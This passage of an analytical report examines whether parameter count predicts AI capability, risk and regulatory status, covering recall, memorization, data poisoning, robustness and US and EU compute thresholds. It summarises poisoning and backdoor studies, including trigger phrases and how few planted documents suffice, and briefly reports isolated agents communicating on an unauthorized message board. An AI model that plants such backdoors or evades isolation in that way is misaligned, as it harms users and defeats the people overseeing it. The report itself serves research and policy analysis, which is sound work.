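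Benjamin and Lawrence also raise the more basic problem that the densing law doesn't hold compute fixed. Developers may simply have spent more and more compute on small models. Xiao and colleagues themselves attribute much of the growth to more and better training data, and note that Llama 3 had 15 trillion training tokens, compared with 1.4 trillion for the first Llama.

Hoffmann's formula gives a rough estimate of how much the extra text could matter. If an 8-billion-parameter model is trained on 15 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion and nothing else changes, its density rises about 8-fold with the constants above, or 2.5-fold with the other published set. Llama 3 came out 14 months after the first Llama, and the densing law implies 16-fold growth over that period. On a log scale, the extra text alone would explain between a third and three quarters of that growth. A developer who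 wants to halve a model's size without losing performance should therefore expect part of the reduction to come from longer training.

Distillation doesn't guarantee a high density either. Xiao and colleagues looked at several models made by shrinking or distilling a larger one, including Llama-3.2-1B and 3B. All but Gemma-2-9B had a lower density than the model they came from, possibly because they weren't trained enough afterward.

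### Recall at a fixed size

Li tested whether the densing law also holds for obscure facts, using the recall benchmark that also serves to estimate model sizes. The data cover 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Li fitted

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(N) + c × months

so that c is the monthly gain at a fixed size. In these data, ten times the parameters add 14.9 points, so a doubling of effective size should add 4.5. If it doubled every 3.5 months, accuracy would rise by about 1.29 points a month, or more than 40 points over the whole period.

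The estimated gain was 0.13 points a month (95 percent interval −0.04 to 0.33), which is far below the prediction and statistically indistinguishable from zero. There may still have been some progress. At 0.13 points a month, a model's effective size for recall would double in a little under three years, and at 0.33 points it would double in 14 months.

Li ran the same kind of regression on scores that developers had published for other tests:

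| Test | What it contains | Models | Gain per month at a fixed size (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 30 | 0.58 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 |
| Li's recall test | Mostly obscure facts | 93 | 0.09 |

(The recall figure differs from 0.13 because this row covers only the models that Li used to calibrate size estimates.)

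Scores have risen faster on tests that depend more on reasoning. SimpleQA supports the result for facts, though it covers only ten models. Some of the gains at the top of the table may not reflect better skills. Xiao and colleagues warn that some developers train on material resembling the benchmarks, which would raise scores especially on well-known tests.

Benjamin and Lawrence tried several ways to overturn the recall result in an earlier version of Li's paper, which covered 96 models and found a trend of −0.10 points a month. They added controls for developer and model family, left out the models that defined the difficulty tiers, and changed the scoring. The trend always stayed within 0.4 points a month of zero.

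Li calls the result a falsification of the densing law, but Benjamin and Lawrence think it shows only that open-weight models of a given size haven't improved on this particular test. They think Xiao and colleagues never meant the law to cover recall of rare facts. The narrower reading seems right, although MMLU, one of the five benchmarks behind the law, does test a good deal of knowledge. The densing law also follows the densest model at each date, whereas Li's regression follows the average.

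### How many bits a parameter holds

One explanation for the difference is that a model can compress skills but not arbitrary facts. A model that has learned how to add can add numbers it has never seen, so it needs to store the method only once, and better training may find a more compact version. But if a museum's founding year could be any year from 1500 to 2025, specifying it takes about 9 bits, however good the training is.

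Two studies have measured how many such bits fit into a parameter:

| | Allen-Zhu and Li | Morris and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training material | Biographies of invented people | Random sequences of tokens |
| Parameters | 1 million to 0.5 billion | 100,000 to 20 million |
| Bits per parameter | About 2 | About 3.6 |

Allen-Zhu and Li gave each invented person a birth date, a birth city, a university and a few other randomly chosen attributes. These amount to 47.6 bits per person, plus a few for the name. The models saw every fact 1,000 times, in varied wording. The researchers used the loss on the facts alone to calculate the minimum number of bits each model must have stored. For every model shape they tried, the best models reached at least 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. By their formulas, ten million such people come to about 516 million bits, which a model with about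 290 million parameters can store almost perfectly.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random tokens instead of text. They drew each token from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a token carries exactly 11 bits and a sequence of 64 tokens carries 704. A trained model can be used to compress the sequences it has memorized. If a sequence takes only 100 bits to encode with the model's help, the model has stored the other 604. As the number of training sequences grew, the total stored rose until it levelled off at an average of 3.5 bits per parameter for models trained at 16-bit precision and 3.8 at 32-bit. The paper's headline figure is 3.6.

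It isn't clear why the two figures differ, but repetition is a likely reason. In the second study, a model with 6.9 million parameters could hold about 36,000 sequences, and its training run was long enough to show it each one about 57,000 times. In the first study, models that saw each fact 100 times instead of 1,000 stored only about 1 bit per parameter. The first study's models also had to learn some English from the biographies.

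At 3.6 bits per parameter, a trillion parameters would hold 450 gigabytes, and at 2 bits they would hold 250. Both figures are large extrapolations, since a trillion parameters is 2,000 times the size of the largest model in the first study and 50,000 times the size of the largest in the second. They also depend on the numerical precision of the parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li found that quantizing full models to 8 bits removed almost no knowledge, but quantizing them to 4 bits reduced their capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. A 4-bit copy may therefore store much less knowledge than the original, though a better quantization method might preserve more.

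At 3.6 bits per parameter, Llama 3 8B could store about 29 billion bits, or only 0.002 bits for each of its 15 trillion training tokens. A model with so little capacity relative to its data has to learn patterns that many texts share. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, memorization increased until the models reached capacity, then gave way to more general learning. In their experiments, double descent also began when the data exceeded the model's capacity.

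### Is recall flat because models are full?

The storage limits are consistent with Li's result but don't fully explain it, because real models seem to recall far less than they could store. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters are enough to store all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks, yet Qwen 2.5 7B couldn't give the founding year of Hunan Normal University.

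Their experiments suggest that junk text takes up some of a model's capacity. When they mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, the models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk, even though each useful fact appeared 100 times in training. Adding a special token to the start of the useful text, much as a web address identifies a page from Wikipedia, reduced the loss from 20-fold to 2-fold. The models learned to prioritize the marked text without being told it was useful.

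If this carries over to real training data, developers could improve recall at a fixed size by choosing, repeating and labeling their data differently. The trend may be flat because developers had other priorities from 2023 to 2026, such as mathematics and programming. If so, it could change well before any model reaches its storage limit.

### Total parameters for facts

Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models in Li's calibration, total parameters account for 67 percent of the variation in recall (R² = 0.67) and active parameters for 41 percent.

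That comparison exaggerates the difference. Benjamin and Lawrence point out that most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and a count that hardly varies can't explain much variation, however important it is. When they compared typical errors in predicting a model's size, using Li's earlier version, they found a smaller gap, with errors of a factor of 1.49 for total parameters and 1.69 for active ones. But they also found that a mixture-of-experts model with 600 billion total parameters, which uses 37 billion per token, recalls about as much as a dense model with 600 billion parameters rather than one with 37 billion.

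The controlled experiments of Allen-Zhu and Li are better evidence, because their models differ only in design. Models with 32 experts stored 1.3 times less knowledge than dense models with the same total number of parameters, although they used 8.8 percent of their parameters for each token. They stored almost nine times as much as a dense model with only that 8.8 percent would store.

Mixture-of-experts models often do worse overall than dense models with the same total number of parameters, and Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that a lack of storage is probably not the reason. The total is therefore a reasonable guide to how many facts a model could hold, but it is a poor guide to how well the model reasons unless the number of active parameters, the training data and the amount of computation at answer time are also known.

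## Does a larger or more complicated model carry more risk?

A model's size helps predict what it can do, at least among models trained in similar ways. Whether size also predicts harm is a separate question. One argument that it should comes from the study of industrial accidents, where some researchers blame disasters on complexity itself.

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed this argument after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). According to *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, the meltdown came from four failures. Three had happened before, and any one would have been easy to handle on its own. Together they produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

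Perrow held that two properties make a system prone to such accidents. The first is complex interactions, where parts can affect one another in ways that the designers didn't plan and the operators can't quickly understand. The second is tight coupling, where there is so little slack that trouble in one part spreads before anyone can stop it. Engineers can add alarms and backups, but these are also parts and bring new interactions. Nobody can list every combination of small failures in advance, so eventually one combination will get past the safeguards. Perrow called these accidents normal because they follow from the design of the system, even if they are rare.

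Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, apply the theory to AI. As signs of complexity, they cite GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, the difficulty of controlling its output and the even greater difficulty of understanding its inner workings. They thought AI was not yet tightly coupled, because few systems connected one model to another, but expected this to change. One of their examples is a language model connected to the brakes and steering of a self-driving car. Agents that run programs and pass work to other agents are now common, so this part of the argument is stronger than it was in 2023.

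Bianchi and colleagues add two more factors, availability and incompleteness. Few organizations can build a reactor, but almost anyone can download a model, so failures can start anywhere. Models are also incomplete, because they work only up to a certain level of accuracy and may fail on unfamiliar inputs. A larger model can carry less risk on these two of the four factors. It is usually less available, because few people own a machine with the terabyte or more of memory that a model like Kimi K3 needs. It is also often less incomplete, because it fails at fewer tasks.

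The theory has some support outside AI. Sammarco's *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* describes a study from 2000 in which oil refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more fires, explosions and accidental releases. But few famous disasters clearly fit the theory. Bianchi and colleagues write that Chernobyl unfolded very much as Perrow had outlined, while *Accidents, Normal* attributes Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the Challenger space shuttle to large, avoidable mistakes.

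The theory also doesn't predict how often accidents will happen. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) relays the objection that an inevitable accident may not matter in practice if the system will be out of use before it happens. So even if the theory applies to AI, it gives no reason to expect a model with ten times as many parameters to have ten times as many accidents.

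### Parts and interactions

Perrow defines complexity by how parts interact, so a system can have many parts without being complex in this sense. *Accidents, Normal* explains that a failure in the middle of an assembly line won't interact unexpectedly with one near the end. But a chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one, so a failure can spread in ways that are hard to follow.

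Sammarco put numbers on this distinction by drawing a system as a diagram of parts connected by arrows. One of the measures is the number of independent paths:

Independent paths = arrows − parts + 2

One of Sammarco's diagrams shows four parts in a row, connected by three arrows that form one path. Another also has four parts, but seven arrows connect them, forming five paths. In an experiment, 32 people operated a simpler and a more complex version of a simulated lighting system and rated the complex one as less predictable, harder to observe and harder to use. This supports the theory only modestly, because just 5 of the 15 measures of structure were correlated with the ratings, and Sammarco recorded people's impressions rather than accidents.

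Larger models are more complex by this kind of measure, which gives the 175 billion figure more support than one might expect. Most parameters are the strengths of connections, so they are more like the arrows in a diagram than its parts. A single feed-forward matrix in GPT-3 connects 12,288 inputs to 49,152 neurons through 604 million weights, and nearly every one of those weights adds an independent path.

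Larger models still aren't necessarily more prone to Perrow's accidents. His theory starts from separate small failures that coincide, but weights don't break individually the way valves do. When a model gives a wrong answer, all its parameters normally have exactly the values that training gave them. The theory also depends on whether operators can understand what is going on, and nobody can work that out by reading the weights of even a small language model. The smallest GPT-3 model has 125 million parameters, far too many to follow by hand. If the danger comes from not understanding the model, it existed long before models reached 175 billion parameters.

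### One network in place of a pipeline

Bianchi and colleagues give an example that illustrates complexity better than the parameter count does. Early translation programs worked in separate steps. One step labeled each word's part of speech, another translated each word, and a later one added the right endings. Developers could check the output of each step and catch errors before the next one. A modern translation system does everything in one neural network, with no intermediate results that a person can easily check.

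Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that treating a large model as a single component only seems to reduce the interactions in a system, because the model itself contains a vast array of components, inputs and human choices. A diagram of the system looks simpler when one model replaces several components, but it leaves out what the model contains.

But the example doesn't show that parameters are the problem either. The new system was harder to check because it lacked the intermediate steps, and a network with a tenth of the parameters would lack them too. The old design also had a weakness, since a mistake that got past the first check could spoil every later step. Bianchi and colleagues make the same point about coupling when they count pipelines of several models as a source of risk. So the single network is worse in one part of their framework and arguably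 better in another, and they don't say how to weigh the two.

They also mention a mistranslation from 2017 that shows how much depends on what happens after a model produces its output. Facebook's software turned "good morning" into "attack them", and the man who had written the greeting was arrested. The error led to an arrest rather than just embarrassment because the authorities acted on it, and a check by someone who could read the original might have prevented that. For the talking car, Bianchi and colleagues recommend a similar precaution, a screen that asks the user to confirm each operation, which would loosen the coupling without changing any of the model's parameters.

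### Hazards of the whole system

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) applies the study of complex systems, such as insect colonies, cities and financial markets, to AI models, how developers train them and the settings where people use them. These systems have many parts, but they are complex because the behavior of the whole is hard to work out from the properties of the parts.

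Kolt and colleagues link size to risk most directly when they discuss emergence, the appearance of new abilities that nobody had predicted. Their early example is GPT-3, which had a similar structure to previous models but, because it was larger, could learn a new task from a few demonstrations in its input. This is a reason for caution about larger models, since a developer can't test in advance for an ability that nobody expects. In their second example, however, the new abilities came from more computation at answer time, so a developer could encounter unexpected abilities even without adding parameters.

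The other dangers they describe depend on connections outside the model. Errors can grow from one generation to the next when developers train new models on the output of old ones. A defect in one widely used model can spread to every product built on it. They treat an AI system's degree of connection to other systems as a central factor and expect less severe risks from one that operates in a closed environment. By this reasoning, a small model that helps run a water supply could be more dangerous than a huge one on an isolated computer.

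Engineers who work on system safety go further and reject the idea that accidents in complex systems are inevitable. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) agree with Perrow about which two properties matter but find his conclusion too pessimistic. They argue that the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, which adds complexity and can cause accidents. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off inside a Michigan reactor and blocked the coolant. But other remedies make a system simpler. Engineers can remove a hazard or separate parts that don't need to interact, as air traffic control does when it divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft apart. They can also limit damage without foreseeing its cause, for example by putting lifeboats on a ship.

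Dulac and colleagues also point out that accidents can happen when no part has failed. This fits AI better than Perrow's picture of coinciding failures, because a model can do exactly what its training rewarded and still cause harm in a setting that its developer didn't have in mind. Kroll and colleagues conclude that safety is a property of the whole deployment, including the people and organizations involved. Their example is a subsystem that Boeing added to its 737 MAX-8. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem had performed well in a military tanker aircraft, but it differed in important ways in the MAX-8, and Boeing didn't tell the pilots. A series of fatal accidents followed. The subsystem's good record in one aircraft didn't establish that it was safe in another, and a parameter count is even weaker evidence of safety because it contains no information about how anyone uses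 the model.

This is a strong argument against using size alone to measure risk. Size could still make some particular harm more likely when everything else stays the same, which experiments can test.

### Where larger models did worse

The best-documented harm that grows with size is memorization. A model that repeats its training text word for word can reveal private information or reproduce copyrighted passages. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the same 825 gigabytes of text. They gave each model the start of passages from that text and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. The share of passages completed exactly rose by 19 percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size.

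To test whether larger models are simply better at guessing how a passage continues, Carlini and colleagues gave the same passages to GPT-2 models, which had learned from different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6 percent of them, compared with 40 percent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, and GPT-2's share didn't grow with the number of parameters. The sample deliberately included many passages that occur repeatedly in the data, so the 40 percent doesn't measure how much of the whole collection the model had memorized. The researchers estimated that the 6-billion-parameter model had memorized at least 1 percent of the collection.

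The length of the prompt mattered more than a tenfold difference in model size. The largest model completed 33 percent of the passages with a 50-token prompt and 65 percent with a 450-token prompt. A service could therefore reduce this risk by limiting prompt length, without using a smaller model.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) had more control over the data in *Hubble*. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on the same text, in which they had planted book passages, biographies and test questions, each appearing between 1 and 256 times. For the same number of repetitions, the larger model memorized more on every task, and its memorization became measurable after fewer repetitions.

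They also found two ways to reduce memorization without changing the model's size. When they planted the same texts in 500 billion tokens of training data instead of 100 billion, the models memorized less. And when the planted texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, a 1-billion-parameter model no longer retained them at the end. Developers usually train larger models on more text. The larger size increases memorization and the extra text reduces it, so the parameter count alone doesn't show whether a larger model memorizes more.

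*Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) compares models with 1 and 3 billion parameters trained under the same conditions. The smaller models were less risky in that they repeated less text word for word, but they also did worse on ordinary tasks. In *Latent Taxonomies* (2026), larger models in the Pythia family memorized new material faster but were slower to extend it correctly to related categories.

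Such comparisons can mislead if the models' training settings differ. In one series of experiments in *TRAP* (2026), a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters seemed to memorize less than one with 70 million. But the smaller model was trained with a learning rate ten times as high, so the difference reflected learning rate rather than size. When all the models had the same settings, size had only a small effect, mostly on how fast they memorized. The training sets had at most 3,268 examples, few enough for models of every size to memorize, so extra capacity may have made little difference.

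Larger models also tend to be more vulnerable to data poisoning, in which someone plants text in the training data to change how the model behaves. The evidence for this trend comes from fine-tuning. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), the attack made a model misjudge negative texts as positive if they contained a certain name. It worked more than twice as often on a model with 3 billion parameters as on one with 770 million. The success rate didn't rise further at 11 billion because the attack already succeeded almost every time at 3 billion.

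Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one on 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 were harmful or biased. Larger models generally learned the bad behavior faster. They also seemed to do so for an attack that teaches a model to write insecure code only when the prompt gives a certain year, but that evidence was inconclusive.

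Google's Gemma 2 family probably showed the opposite trend, with larger models less affected. Bowen and colleagues suggest this exception could offer ideas for protecting large models. It might also have less to do with size than it seems, because developers can train models in the same family differently. Gemma-2-9B, for instance, was distilled from a larger model.

### Where size made no consistent difference

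Poisoning during pretraining looks different. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. Large models train on so much text that even this share would be enormous, so they seemed harder to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough to poison a model regardless of its size.

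They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in the input. In the main comparison, each model saw about 20 tokens of text per parameter, as Hoffmann's rule recommends, so the poisoned share became smaller and smaller as the models grew. With an average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document, 250 documents make up these shares:

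| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The attack worked at all four model sizes with 250 documents but failed with 100. For the largest model, 0.1 percent of the training data would have been about 155,000 documents, so the older assumption overstated the number needed by a factor of several hundred.

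The number of poisoned documents needed may vary somewhat with model size. Souly and colleagues tried only 100, 250 and 500 documents, so one model could need more than twice as many as another without the experiment showing it. But any such difference is small compared with the 22-fold range in model size. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, which made little difference to the attack.

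Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning becomes easier as models grow, because larger models usually learn from more web pages. This gives an attacker more places to plant the same 250 documents. A small model trained on as many pages would give the attacker as many opportunities. Developers now train small models on trillions of tokens, so these models may be just as exposed.

The experiment doesn't show that such an attack would survive in a finished product. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar backdoor, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors survive safety training. They cite work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but those backdoors didn't come from pretraining. So a model's size could affect whether a backdoor persists, even if it doesn't affect how many documents are needed to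 plant one.

Attacks on finished models gave the most mixed results. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Most of the tests were classification tasks, such as deciding whether an email is spam. In the main attack, a program searches for ten tokens that make the model answer wrongly when added to the end of the input. Howe and colleagues counted only inputs that the model had classified correctly before the attack, to avoid mistaking lack of ability for lack of robustness.

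In the Pythia family, the effect of size depended on the task:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Judging whether a film review is positive | The attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20 percent of the time against the largest |
| Detecting spam | A model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million |
| Judging whether one word is longer than another | Size made no difference |

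None of these models had received any safety training. When Howe and colleagues trained them on examples of successful attacks, robustness improved at every size. On several tasks, five rounds of this training cut the attack's success rate from more than 90 percent to less than 20. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same robustness, but more computation in total. They were also more robust than smaller models when the attacker put the extra tokens near the end of the input instead of at the very end, although no model was reliably robust when the tokens came first.

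At every model size, if an attacker and a defender both doubled their computation, the attacker would benefit more. This advantage shrank as the models grew, so Howe and colleagues think that defenders of much larger models might eventually benefit more, though this extrapolates from classifiers with fewer than 12 billion parameters. Still, in a smaller test with safety-trained chat models, the larger ones resisted attacks better.

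### What the parameter count leaves out

In these experiments, a few rounds of training against attacks often improved robustness more than a large increase in parameters did. Training can also make a model more dangerous without adding parameters. Bowen and colleagues report that fine-tuning could make leading GPT models refuse less than 4 percent of harmful requests.

The parameter count also excludes safeguards outside the model. A company can put a filter in front of its model, limit the length of prompts or watch for suspicious use. Someone who downloads the same model can run it without any of these, so two deployments with identical parameters can carry very different risks.

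The harm a model's mistakes can cause depends on its tools and permissions. If the model can only write text, its bad advice does harm only when a person acts on it. A model that can also delete files or send payments makes mistakes that take effect immediately unless something stops them. In Perrow's terms, each permission can tighten the coupling, and requiring confirmation loosens it.

Risk also depends on how many copies of a model are running. Suppose a model makes a harmful mistake in one of every 100,000 actions, and each copy takes 1,000 actions a day. A single copy will make one such mistake every 100 days on average, while 1,200 copies will make 12 a day. A smaller model can therefore make more harmful mistakes in total, because the same computing budget can run about ten times as many copies of a model with a tenth of the active parameters. The total will go up unless the smaller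 model is used less or makes harmful mistakes less often.

Multiplying by the number of copies also assumes that they fail independently. But copies of the same model have the same weaknesses, so an input that makes one fail will probably make many others fail. They may also influence one another. In August 2026, the evaluator METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in a cybersecurity test had communicated on an unauthorized message board. Accidents that arise from interactions between agents are closer to what Perrow had in mind than anything inside a single network. A model's parameter count doesn't reflect these interactions, since it stays the same however many copies are running.

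### Harms that these experiments did not test

None of the experiments above varied the size of models that work together as agents, so the effect of size on accidents in such groups is an open question. Larger models might cause more accidents because they can do more, or fewer because they make fewer mistakes.

The experiments also didn't measure whether a model could help someone carry out a biological attack or break into a computer system. These are among the harms from powerful models that worry people most, and the results on memorization, poisoning and robustness are no substitute for measuring them. A model can leak its training data without being able to plan anything, and a model that resists attacks well may have dangerous abilities that its developer hasn't safeguarded against misuse.

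Models of a given size have improved quickly on reasoning tests but hardly at all at recalling obscure facts. If dangerous tasks follow the same pattern, small models would continue to struggle with those that require a lot of obscure knowledge, unless the models can look things up. But smaller and smaller models would become able to do the tasks that depend mainly on reasoning and tool use. A size limit that excluded every model capable of those tasks could then fail to do so a year later.

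That is a prediction. To test it, researchers would have to train models of several sizes on the same data, give them the same tools and the same amount of computation at answer time, and remove their safeguards so as not to mistake a refusal for an inability. Comparing models already on the market would not be enough.

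## How laws use model size as a threshold

Regulators have to decide which models to scrutinize before any of them has caused harm, and usually before anyone has run careful experiments on size and danger. They therefore need a quantity that developers can measure early, ideally before training starts. A recital in the European Union's AI Act, one of the introductory paragraphs that help to interpret its articles, states that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risks. California's law on frontier models has a state agency review its definitions every year and favor ones that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. Parameter counts are easy to verify for open-weight models but are poor predictors of capabilities and risks, and lawmakers now rely mostly on training compute.

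### Parameter counts in the legal texts

*Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed in October 2023, defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one with "at least tens of billions of parameters". The model also had to be useful in many contexts and perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons.

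The order didn't specify whether to count total or active parameters. It probably meant the total, since it applied to models that "contain" this many parameters and defined a model weight as any numerical parameter that helps determine the output. Mistral Small 4 is large enough if its 119 billion total parameters count, but not if only its 6.5 billion active parameters do. The ambiguity had little practical effect, because the order's interim reporting rules used compute instead, and President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

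The European Union's AI Act uses the number of parameters to classify models in two places. Under *Recital 98*, a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels, for example by predicting the next token), should count as general enough to be a general-purpose model. *Annex XIII* lists the number of parameters first among the criteria the European Commission can use to designate a model as having systemic risk, even if the model hasn't reached the compute threshold. But the annex gives no minimum number of parameters and no rule for weighing them against the other criteria, which include the data, the compute, test results and the number of users.

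The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 replaced the recital's threshold of one billion parameters with a compute threshold of 10²³ FLOP. The draft had used 10²², according to the law firm Freshfields. By C = 6ND, a model with one billion parameters reaches 10²² FLOP after 1.7 trillion tokens and 10²³ after 17 trillion, so the final threshold corresponds to a dataset ten times as large for a model of that size. The threshold is only indicative. A model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, however much compute its training took, and a very versatile model can qualify with less than 10²³ FLOP.

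### The compute thresholds

These are the main thresholds in US and EU texts:

| Text | Training compute | Consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU guidelines | More than 10²³ FLOP, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | Probably a general-purpose model | Applied since August 2025 |
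| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and so to pose systemic risk | In force |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Transparency and incident reports, with further duties for large companies | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Much the same as in California | Takes effect in January 2027 |

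The 2023 order also required owners of large computing clusters to report them, with the limit set at a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second. At 40 percent utilization, a cluster of that size would take about a month to reach the order's other limit of 10²⁶ operations, so the two were well matched.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, shows that California's compute total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes as well as the first training run. Including these later stages matters more as developers put more compute into them. The law applies once training starts, if the developer intends to use enough compute to cross the threshold. A small company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model is probably not a "frontier developer", because that definition refers to the compute the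 company itself has used or plans to use.

The duties also depend on revenue. Every frontier developer has to publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Only developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarize their risk assessments.

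New York's original bill used different criteria. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million worth of compute to train, as well as models distilled from those if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text from the New York State Senate now has California's definition of a frontier model and its $500 million revenue test, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It no longer has the clause on distilled models, so a developer can distill a frontier model into a small one that stays below the threshold, even if the small model can do many of the same things.

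The laws also differ in which operations they count. The American texts include integer operations, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by switching to integer arithmetic. The European Union's Article 51 refers only to floating-point operations. The 2023 order defined a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, which makes a multiplication and the addition after it two operations. The California and New York definitions don't make clear whether the pair counts as one or two.

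### Two models on either side of the European line

DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B show how compute and parameter counts can disagree. Their developers have published all the numbers that the formula needs:

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 405 billion |
| Active parameters (N) | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
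| Compute (6ND) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Compared with 10²⁵ | A third of the threshold | Almost four times the threshold |

DeepSeek-V3 is below the European threshold even though it has more total parameters than Llama, which is above it. No minimum number of total parameters could therefore include Llama and leave out DeepSeek-V3. Ranking the two by active parameters gives the right order, but only because both models were trained on about the same amount of text.

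Using DeepSeek-V3's total parameter count of 671 billion as N would wrongly put the model over the legal threshold, at 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the limit. Later training could also take the model over the threshold, since Article 51 counts cumulative compute. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 by training V3 further, but this would have needed twice as much compute as the original training to bring the total to 10²⁵ FLOP.

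The same arithmetic is a quick check for any open-weight model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but only 104 billion are active, so it reaches the European threshold at 16 trillion training tokens and the Californian one at 160 trillion.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend the use of compute as a legal threshold in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and that more capable models can do more damage. A developer can work out the compute before training starts, and others can check it against records of chip use. Compute is also hard to reduce without making the model worse. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold leaves out most universities and small companies.

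Running 10²⁶ operations costs roughly $200 million, so hardly anyone will cross that threshold by accident. This assumes a chip that has a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, runs at 40 percent utilization and costs $3 an hour. At that rate, the computation takes about 70 million chip-hours.

A parameter limit would be easier to get around than a limit on training compute. By sharing experts between blocks, as Jaggi did, a developer could roughly halve a model's parameter count and stay under a legal limit without making the model any safer. Halving training compute usually makes a model less capable, unless the developer has found a more efficient way to train.

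Heim and Koessler recommend compute only as an initial filter. Crossing the threshold should lead to closer examination, such as testing, and the results should determine which safeguards the developer needs. A threshold used this way can misclassify many models and still be useful. If it includes a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary testing and paperwork. Missing a dangerous model is much worse, and critics have a stronger case against the threshold on that point.

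### What a compute threshold misses

Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed compute threshold is bound to fail. Better data, better training methods and distillation let a developer build a more capable model with the same compute.

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which puts it above the European threshold. Llama 3.3 70B did better than the original GPT-4 on the benchmark index that Erdil used, but it falls below the threshold because training 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes only 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If GPT-4's abilities justified extra scrutiny in 2023, the same abilities in a model that anyone can download should justify it too.

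One reply is that new dangers will probably appear first in the models with the most compute, so a threshold near the frontier gives regulators early warning. Tests on the first dangerous models also show what to look for in smaller ones. This is a good argument for having a threshold, but a threshold doesn't help much once smaller models have the same abilities. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may come to pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation.

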